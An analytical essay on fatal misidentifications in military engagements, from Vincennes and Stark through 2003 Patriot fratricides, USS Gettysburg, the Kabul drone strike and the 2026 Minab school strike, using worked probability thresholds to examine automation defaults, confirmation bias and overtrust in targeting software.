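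According to the tapes, Flight 655 climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was flying at about 380 knots, inside its assigned airway and a little over three miles from the centreline. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the data for 33 seconds after the hit, when the falling wreckage was passing that height. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor.

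Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator, already sure the aircraft was an F-14, unconsciously made the data fit an attack. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude. Either way, checking the altitude would have taken seconds. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show it, but the adviser had a console that did and passed on the reports without looking at it.

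Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because a climbing aircraft at that range could still attack and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and airways. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. Crowe is right that no single reading ruled out an attack, but the climb, the civil code and the position inside the airway all suggested an airliner, and Rogers never had all three together.

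Two officers on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, remembered identifying the aircraft as a regular Iranian passenger flight, and their captain judged it no threat. He based this partly on the fact that it would not pass close to Sides, which did not apply to Vincennes. His other reasons, which were the missing radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the record of earlier flights, applied equally to both ships.

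### How the time ran out

The Mirage covered about five miles a minute and the airliner about six, so checks that were easy at long range became impossible within a few minutes.

| Moment | Range in nautical miles | Time left | What the crew could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark: radar contact | 70 | 11 minutes to the first hit | Radio the pilot, fetch the captain, fill the empty posts |
| Stark: "No, wait" | 43 | 6 minutes | Radio the pilot, arm the chaff, turn the ship |
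| Stark: the Mirage turns | 32.5 | 4 minutes | Aim a fire-control radar at the Mirage, switch on the Phalanx |
| Stark: first launch | 22.5 | 2 minutes | Use chaff and the gun against the missile |
| Vincennes: first detection | 47 | 7 minutes to the order to fire | Query the transponder correctly, compare the track with the airline schedule |
| Vincennes: report to the commander | 28 | 3 minutes | Ask Sides for its assessment |
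| Vincennes: first planned firing point | 20 | 1.5 minutes | Read the altitude, query the transponder again |
| Vincennes: first report of descent | 15 to 12 | Under 30 seconds | Read the altitude |

Abstention meant something different on each ship. Stark's crew could safely hold fire on the Mirage only if they were ready for it to launch missiles. Arming the chaff took 45 seconds and would have hurt nobody if the pilot had flown past. The gun would have needed more preparation, because the missiles came in near the edge of its field of fire and the ship would have had to turn. On Vincennes, abstention would have meant letting a possible fighter come close enough to attack while relying on close-in defences, and one of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order.

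The safest time for Stark to gather more information was when the Mirage was 70 miles away. The Exocet had a nominal range of 38 miles, so the Mirage was about a minute from being able to fire when Moncrief said to wait. A radio call at 70 miles would have left about six minutes for a reply. Vincennes was so close to the airport that its crew had only seven minutes in all. Fogarty considered visual identification by another aircraft the only positive way to tell an airliner from a fighter, but no American aircraft was near enough, and someone would have had to send one before Flight 655 took off. Even without another aircraft, the crew had the altitude reading available throughout.

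As for delay, Vincennes's crew did defer to the task force commander by asking him to agree. But he had no live data feed and knew only what they reported, so his agreement rested on the same mistaken label. Sides had its own radar, and its officers had their own opinion, so asking them would have added new information. On Stark, Moncrief sent for the captain only after the first launch. Even if Brindel had answered at once, he would have had two minutes to understand the situation, find the missing operators and act.

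Neither crew had much opportunity to terminate its mission in the final minutes. A ship at 30 knots covers half a mile a minute, so Vincennes could not have moved out of the aircraft's path. Its crew would have had to avoid the gun battle or break it off before the airliner took off. Switching off the missiles would have saved the airliner, but would also have left the ship exposed if the aircraft had really been an F-14. Stark's Phalanx gun illustrates that risk, because it was on standby, and so effectively switched off, when the attack began.

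### Why waiting did not help Vincennes

Rogers held fire for about a minute and a half after the aircraft passed 20 miles. He was right to wait, since the aircraft might have turned away or answered, and he could still shoot later. But the evidence he received in that time was of little use for telling a fighter from an airliner.

The radio challenges were the main test, but a hostile pilot would probably ignore them and an airliner's crew might well miss them. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the international distress frequency, because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. The calls also did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and some on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Iranian military aircraft did not always stay silent, since the crew of an Iranian patrol plane had answered a challenge at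 06:48.

The aircraft's silence was only weak evidence that it was attacking, as some invented numbers illustrate. If an attacker ignores 95 per cent of challenges and a busy airliner crew misses 80 per cent, one unanswered call multiplies the odds of an attacker by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Nine unanswered calls would multiply the odds by 4.7 if each were independent. But if the pilots are not listening, they will miss the ninth call for the same reason as the first, and the multiplier for all nine stays close to 1.19.

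The other tests were no better at identifying the aircraft. The absence of radar signals was consistent with a fighter flying with its radar off, but also with this airliner, whose weather radar none of the three American ships detected. When Rogers had a fire-control radar aimed at the aircraft, it did not react. Airliners normally carry no equipment that would warn them of such radar, so the lack of a reaction, if anything, suggested an airliner.

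Altitude, by contrast, could help distinguish an airliner from an attacker. If a steady climb is ten times as likely from a departing airliner as from an attacker, one correct reading changes the odds from 4 to 1 in favor of an attack to 2.5 to 1 against. Altitude data arrived every few seconds throughout the delay and showed the aircraft climbing, but Rogers was told it was descending.

Meanwhile, the crew had more and more to lose by holding fire. At 28 miles, they lost almost nothing by waiting because the missiles would still work at 20. At ten miles, waiting meant giving up one of the last good chances to shoot. If the estimated probability of an attack stays the same while the loss from waiting grows, firing will eventually look like the better choice. Such a delay only postpones the shot unless someone uses the time to learn something new.

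### Did Stark make Vincennes readier to fire?

There is good evidence that the Stark attack had some influence on Rogers's decision. Crowe wrote that, because of Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may use force. The new rules stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty lists the attack among the main grounds for Rogers's decision and mentions that the thought of it was part of the strain on the crew. Officers also knew what had happened to their colleagues on Stark. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the investigation had focused on the crew's actions because the ship never fired a shot in its own defence. Brindel and Moncrief both left the Navy.

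The record does not support the stronger claim that the attack on Stark caused the shooting. The rules in force before that attack already gave captains the right and the duty to protect their ships, and stated that American forces did not intend to absorb a first attack. The revision may have changed the rules' emphasis more than the captains' authority, although the censored text makes this hard to check. Rogers's list of reasons for firing, from which censors removed one item, does not mention Stark. It includes the F-14s newly based at Bandar Abbas, intelligence warnings for the holiday weekend and the Iranian fighters that had flown during a sea battle in April.

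Sides is also evidence against the stronger claim. Its officers knew about Stark and served in the same force, yet they judged the same aircraft harmless. American ships had issued 150 challenges in the month before, two of them to commercial aircraft, and shot down no airliner. Vincennes differed in that it was fighting a gun battle and had a false transponder reading and a false report that the aircraft was descending. The most likely effect of Stark was on how Rogers acted while he was still in doubt. Crowe defended the decision by arguing that Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gun battle "until proved otherwise", and Rogers never received that proof. A captain who reasons this way treats an unidentified aircraft as a target by default, whereas Stark's crew had treated theirs as harmless.

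### What a missed engagement costs

That default is tempting in defence against an incoming attack. A munition that leaves a parked truck alone can often come back to it, but Stark's crew had no second chance once the missiles hit. A rule of letting every doubtful contact go would not have saved the 37 people who died.

The deaths a missed engagement could cause still do not justify firing on weak evidence. If deaths are the only measure, with 37 for a missed engagement and 290 for a false one, the engagement threshold is 290/327, or 0.89. A captain who feared losing 290 of his own crew would have a threshold of 0.5. Both thresholds are inconsistent with a rule that treats an aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise. Rogers could not know how many people were on board, but the airport had ten civilian flights scheduled that day, and the crew had the timetable.

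Much of the conflict disappears when a ship can leave the aircraft alone and wait to defend against any missile it fires. Nobody is aboard an Exocet, so shooting at one carries little risk of killing the wrong people, and using chaff carries even less. A crew with working defences of this kind can demand better evidence before firing on an aircraft. Stark's crew had the equipment but did not use it. This approach works only if the defences can stop a missile at short range and the crew or the software can tell a missile from an aircraft.

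## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft misidentified as missiles, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose computer can classify a target and launch an interceptor without further human action. These incidents therefore resemble the use of an autonomous weapon more closely than those involving the Stark and Vincennes, where people made every decision.

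### What the two modes leave to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where the crew watch a screen of tracks, each representing one object in the air. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of a British inquiry into the first shooting, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The crew of Vincennes used the same kind of transponder check. The IFF codes that mattered in Iraq were the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1.

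Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the computer does. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

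An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly there, and a wasted interceptor matters little in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and mistakes are much more likely. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraqi Scud missiles was too fast and complex for operators to control step by step. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but nothing worse happened, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

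In 2003 the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, they had no general air defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight successfully, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

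### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, its flight profile met a Patriot battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

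The British Board of Inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, and counted those rules among the causes of the shootdown. It also criticised the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

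Identification failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. At the battery, nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Board thought this might have made the codes harder to get and counted their absence as a contributory factor. However, if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have replied to a Mode 1 query either.

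The missing Mode 4 reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it looked. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, both in the war and in many training exercises. Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly aircraft in fifty fails to reply and that a missile never replies. A missing reply then shortens the odds against a missile from 4,000 to 1 to 80 to 1. Even a crew willing to fire at odds of 10 to 1 against would need a flight profile eight times as likely from a missile as from an aircraft. A steady descent towards an air base may not have been that distinctive when judged by very broad criteria.

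Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Unlike on Vincennes, the radar would have supplied useful evidence without anyone asking a question. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Firing early at a missile may leave time for a second shot if the first misses, but a crew with a minute to decide can wait for part of it and still fire.

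### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that the batteries stayed in automatic mode but crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The effect of returning it to ready depended on the battery's mode.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What happens to a track classified as a missile if nobody acts |
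|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No launch |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Launch |

On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

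The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches to its own seeker on the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. In Hawley's account, the seeker found no ballistic missile, only White's F/A-18, which happened to be there. The Defense Science Board says instead that the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile, but cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. If Hawley is right, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the track that triggered the launch did not come from his aircraft.

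Hawley gives no decision time for this crew. Once a launcher was ready, no further decision was needed to fire, and the crew could hold back only by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting it. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight and doubts the launch crew even knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

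Of the eleven Patriot engagements, nine were against real missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the two errors were only about one in 20,000. Crews who had learned from long quiet shifts that the system rarely made mistakes had no reason to expect the higher rate when it showed a missile on the screen.

The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. Data links between air defence units were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". The British Board thought the Tornado's crew would have been more likely to survive if the Patriot operators had had a wider view of the airspace, because the operators could then have recognised a friendly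 aircraft with a broken transponder.

Hawley puts more weight on training and staffing. After 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews and drilled them more in fixed procedures than in judging unclear cases. People are bad at watching a system that almost never requires intervention, and when it does, they have to work out what is happening before they can act. A general Hawley quotes called this 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and "one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode it is in.

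Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the verdict, but the two boards largely agreed with him about how crews were taught to treat the computer. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 journal article on military accidents, also examines the Patriot shootings and looks for their causes in how armed forces acquire and develop software. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and then proceeds through testing to field use without returning to earlier stages.

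### What changed afterwards

After the second shooting, the U.S. Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to request approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

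The Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight to the firing decision and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, operators who faced unscripted situations still made mistakes like those of 2003.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing more data between units, giving operators more control over major actions and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. These measures cost little compared with the loss of an aircraft, and an airborne check might have exposed the Tornado's fault hours before the aircraft reached the battery.

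### What should happen by default

Patriot's designers and users had to decide what a launcher would do if nobody acted and how the computer would treat an object that did not identify itself.

Firing by default when the crew does not act is defensible against ballistic missiles. At the threshold of 0.091 used for the ship's gun, firing is the better default if more than one in eleven of the tracks that a crew cannot resolve in time are real missiles. When many missiles arrive together, a rule that waits for an operator's approval could let most of them through. The case for firing by default is weaker against anti-radiation missiles, which threaten mainly the battery and can resemble a descending aircraft. A battery may also be able to protect itself by switching off its radar, as a radar under attack by Harpy can, but the crew would then be unable to detect ballistic missiles for a time.

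The second default is harder to defend. A correct coded reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence may come from a missile, a failed power supply or a battery with no codes. If the computer counts silence towards "missile", it treats an equipment fault as evidence of an attack. It could instead leave a silent object unidentified and prompt another step, such as calling a neighbouring unit or tracking the object for a few more seconds. This need not stop the battery from firing at ballistic missiles, since their flight path may be enough to justify it.

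Standby was a sensible fallback state, but commanders gave too little thought to how a battery would leave it. Returning a launcher to ready should have been a separate decision from firing. A designer could keep the two separate by making the system switch to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher comes off standby, so that firing requires a second, unmistakable command.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

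A crew can also treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile when the computer does not. Early on 22 December 2024, the crew of USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, fired over the Red Sea at two F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman. One aircraft was lost, and both crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up when a decision looks wrong) on the cruiser.

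The Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the group that night. Several sources of information failed at once as the jets came back. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists a broken IFF system, a fault in the radar of the group's early-warning aircraft and a helicopter landing that reduced the cruiser's own radar coverage. A new team was taking over the combat information center, and according to The Washington Times (2025), its members did not know the IFF system had failed.

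The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, an unknown object approaching the ship would very likely have been a missile. But reasoning by elimination requires an accurate account of friendly aircraft, and Gettysburg had spent just seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. The same false belief applied to every returning jet, so the errors were not independent. The crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

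The second missile launched about a minute after the first. Although someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," the officer supervising the watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

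Accounts differ on what happened to that second missile. Marine Corps Times reports that the jet's crew accelerated and prepared to eject, then saw the missile's motor burn out before the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water. AP reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated". All three accounts could be true if someone aboard the ship cut the missile's guidance and the jet's crew saw only the miss. In that case, an abort in flight saved two people after every earlier check had failed. If the missile simply missed, the crew survived because of luck and the pilot's acceleration.

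Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. That criticism is fair, but the crew's predecessors had not told them about faults in the equipment. In The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy official says that the software problem affecting IFF was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives.

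## Strikes that killed civilians in Kabul (2021) and Minab (2026)

The crews who fired on friendly or civilian aircraft had minutes at most to decide, but in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces watched a car for eight hours before destroying it and killing ten civilians, seven of them children. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had been recognisable as a school on satellite images for about eight years. People approved both strikes, and in each case someone in the American government had seen, or could easily have seen, evidence that should have stopped the attack.

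### Eight hours over Kabul

In August 2021 the United States was evacuating people through Kabul's airport at the end of its war in Afghanistan. On 26 August an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans at an airport gate. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that there were more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the U.S. strike, some of them conflicting (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. This detail did less to narrow the search than a rarer car would have, because the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out.

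On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and the drones followed it for the rest of the day. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer who worked for a California-based aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation to reconstruct how military analysts interpreted his movements. Central Command finished the investigation a week and a half after the strike, but Khan's newspaper had to sue to obtain the pages.

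The analysts were part of an effort run by a strike cell in Qatar, which decided when the drones would fire. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the cell took notice when someone handed Ahmadi a computer bag, because the attackers of 26 August had used one.

| What the drones showed | How the military read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| A man at the first stop hands over a computer bag | A link to the attack of 26 August | Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop |
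| The car makes many stops across the city | A route chosen to avoid security cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully load containers into the boot | Explosives | He was taking water home |
| Someone shuts the gate behind the car, and someone runs in the courtyard | Accomplices at a staging point | He had arrived home |
| A large fireball follows the missile's explosion | Confirmation of a bomb in the car | A propane tank had probably caught fire |

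Ahmadi dropped off his last passenger at 4:39 in the afternoon and backed into the courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4:51. One witness told the investigators that by then new intelligence indicated the attack on the airport would not come until the next day. The strike cell was worried about losing the car and fired a Hellfire missile, which hit at 4:53.

McKenzie explained that, to protect bystanders, the cell waited for the car to stop and set the missile to explode inside it. This delay probably made the outcome worse. Ahmadi was apparently alone in the car for the twelve minutes after 4:39. A strike on a city street would have endangered other people, but in the courtyard his family was around him. According to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, the missile killed Ahmadi, his 20-year-old son, his cousin and seven children aged between 2 and 16.

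Nobody in the strike cell noticed a child before the launch. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later found one in footage from two minutes before it, and told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious". According to Just Security, Said also said that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch. The CIA was following the car with its own drone. Khan's newspaper confirmed that this drone picked up children moments before impact, possibly in the car, but the CIA's analysts were elsewhere and their information did not reach the strike cell in time. Within 20 minutes of the strike, officers learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties, and within three hours the analysts had concluded that at least three children were dead.

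### Why more watching did not help

McKenzie stressed that this was "not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he said the cell did not have the "luxury of time" to study how the people it was watching normally lived. Both statements are defensible. The cell could not have learned a stranger's routine in eight hours, but it had time to ask whose building the stranger kept visiting, and nobody seems to have done so.

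The common error in the table is confirmation bias, a tendency to look for or interpret evidence in a way that supports an existing belief. The pictures were accurate, so the sensors were not at fault. The analysts took the containers for explosives partly because they already suspected the car, and then counted the supposed explosives as a further reason to suspect it.

Some invented numbers show how fast this adds up. Suppose that after the first stop there is a one in five chance that the car is the attackers', or odds of 1 to 4, and that the drones then record six ambiguous acts over the day. If each act is really only 10 per cent more likely from an attacker than from a commuter, the odds rise to 1.77 to 4, a probability of 0.31. If the analysts watch the same footage but treat each act as twice as likely from an attacker, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

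A probability of 0.31 would not by itself rule out the strike. If failing to stop a real bomb led to another attack like that of 26 August, which killed 183 people, and a mistaken strike killed ten, as this one did, the threshold for engaging would be 10/193, or about 0.05. But that calculation assumes the only choices were to fire at once or let the bomb through. The car was parked behind walls with several drones overhead, the airport's defenders had closed its gates, and the latest intelligence suggested an attack the next day.

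This example assumes that waiting ten more minutes would have given a real bomber an extra 1 in 50 chance of getting through and would have exposed a mistake one time in four. If the probability that the car carries a bomber is 0.31, waiting adds an expected 1.1 deaths and saves an expected 1.7 lives, so the cell should wait. At 0.94, waiting adds 3.4 deaths and saves 0.15 lives, so the cell should fire. The bias therefore made the car look hostile and also made checking again seem pointless.

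The fact most likely to have changed the outcome was whose compound Ahmadi's car visited for about three and a half hours that day. McKenzie acknowledged afterwards that it included an office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International. If an attacker is only a twentieth as likely as a commuter to spend half the day at an aid group's office, that fact cuts the odds that Ahmadi was an attacker from an inflated 16 to 1 to slightly below even. According to Just Security, the strike cell apparently did not know what the building was. The same article describes a strike in Afghanistan six years earlier that killed more than forty people at a hospital run by an aid organisation, after the Air Force failed to ensure that an aircrew had, and properly used, its list of protected sites.

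The threat to the airport was real, and a rocket attack came the next day from a spot about 200 metres from Ahmadi's first stop. Journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. McKenzie still maintained that the first compound belonged to ISIS-K, but Khan's newspaper found that it was the home of Ahmadi's boss. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and the mistake lay in connecting it to that particular house and car. McKenzie also said the military tracked other people that day, but none as closely, because it lacked the resources. The false engagement may therefore have made a missed engagement more likely, because it kept the drones over the wrong car.

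### What the investigators recommended

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly in the strike. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties), the public summary of his classified report, attributes the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". It finds no violation of law and concludes that those involved believed they were stopping an imminent attack. It recommends reducing the risk of confirmation bias, sharing more information during an operation and reviewing how strike teams check for civilians.

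The proposed remedy for bias was a "red team" that would sit with the strike team and question its conclusions, according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive. Said told reporters that the red team should ask, "what else could it be?" The proposal for better communication addressed a more basic fault, which was that the drone crews were separate from the strike cell and could give it extra context only through a text chat.

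OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike. That may be true of chat messages, where a busy team can explain away one more ambiguous detail. It is less convincing for the CIA's sighting of children, which left little to interpret.

Said also limited his recommendations to hurried strikes in self-defence. The Strategist's *Fighting assumptions* notes that the rules for such strikes did not require the cell to consult its superiors, so nobody outside it examined its interpretation. Just Security objects that the faults were not unique to that day, and an older case supports this. The New York Times found in a hidden Pentagon archive that in November 2015 American forces watched a man drag something into a building in Ramadi, Iraq, recorded it as an "unknown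 heavy object", and bombed the building without identifying it. A military review established that the object was a child.

In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan to prevent civilian deaths that included training on cognitive bias and teams to assess harm to civilians. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) appeared the same month but is classified.

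### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States began its war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that had once been part of an adjacent naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

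Counts of the dead in Minab differ. Most later reports put the number of children killed at about 120. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times, puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

Central Command opened an investigation in March 2026. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the account of how the mistake happened comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. According to people briefed on their work, officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

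The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a longer series of failures. Satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

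From there the site went into Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data for planning and directing operations. The system included the site among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine in recent years.

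Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account, in which three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that the military bypassed them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software, or different people using the same software. A designer would need to add a warning if none existed, or make an existing one harder to ignore.

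Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Neither statement establishes how much the software contributed. Even if Palantir is correct, the staff may not have understood that checking the data was their job. Psychologists have long studied this kind of overtrust in automated advice.

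In the strongest official criticism so far, a United Nations fact-finding mission found in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. It also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, as the law of armed conflict requires. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, saying it had achieved nothing for human rights.

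The Pentagon had still not published its own findings on the Minab strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised to share the truth once investigators established it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The investigators submitted their work to Central Command in April. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the report was then delayed because failures going back years had to be examined. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

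### Doubt that a confidence score does not show

In Kabul the evidence was plainly ambiguous, since a container in a car boot might hold almost anything. A rule that made the strike cell hold back when its confidence was low might have worked if someone had estimated that confidence honestly. On Bloomberg's account of Minab, such a rule would not have applied, because the site had a settled classification, precise coordinates and no conflicting entry in the database. The missiles hit the location the planners had chosen, but its function had changed about nine years earlier.

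A database entry for a military site becomes less reliable as it ages, but its wording stays the same. Suppose that 2 per cent of military sites change their use each year. The probability that a site identified with certainty nine years ago is still military is then 0.98^9, or 0.83. The entry looks as certain as it did on the first day unless the software displays its age and lowers the probability to match.

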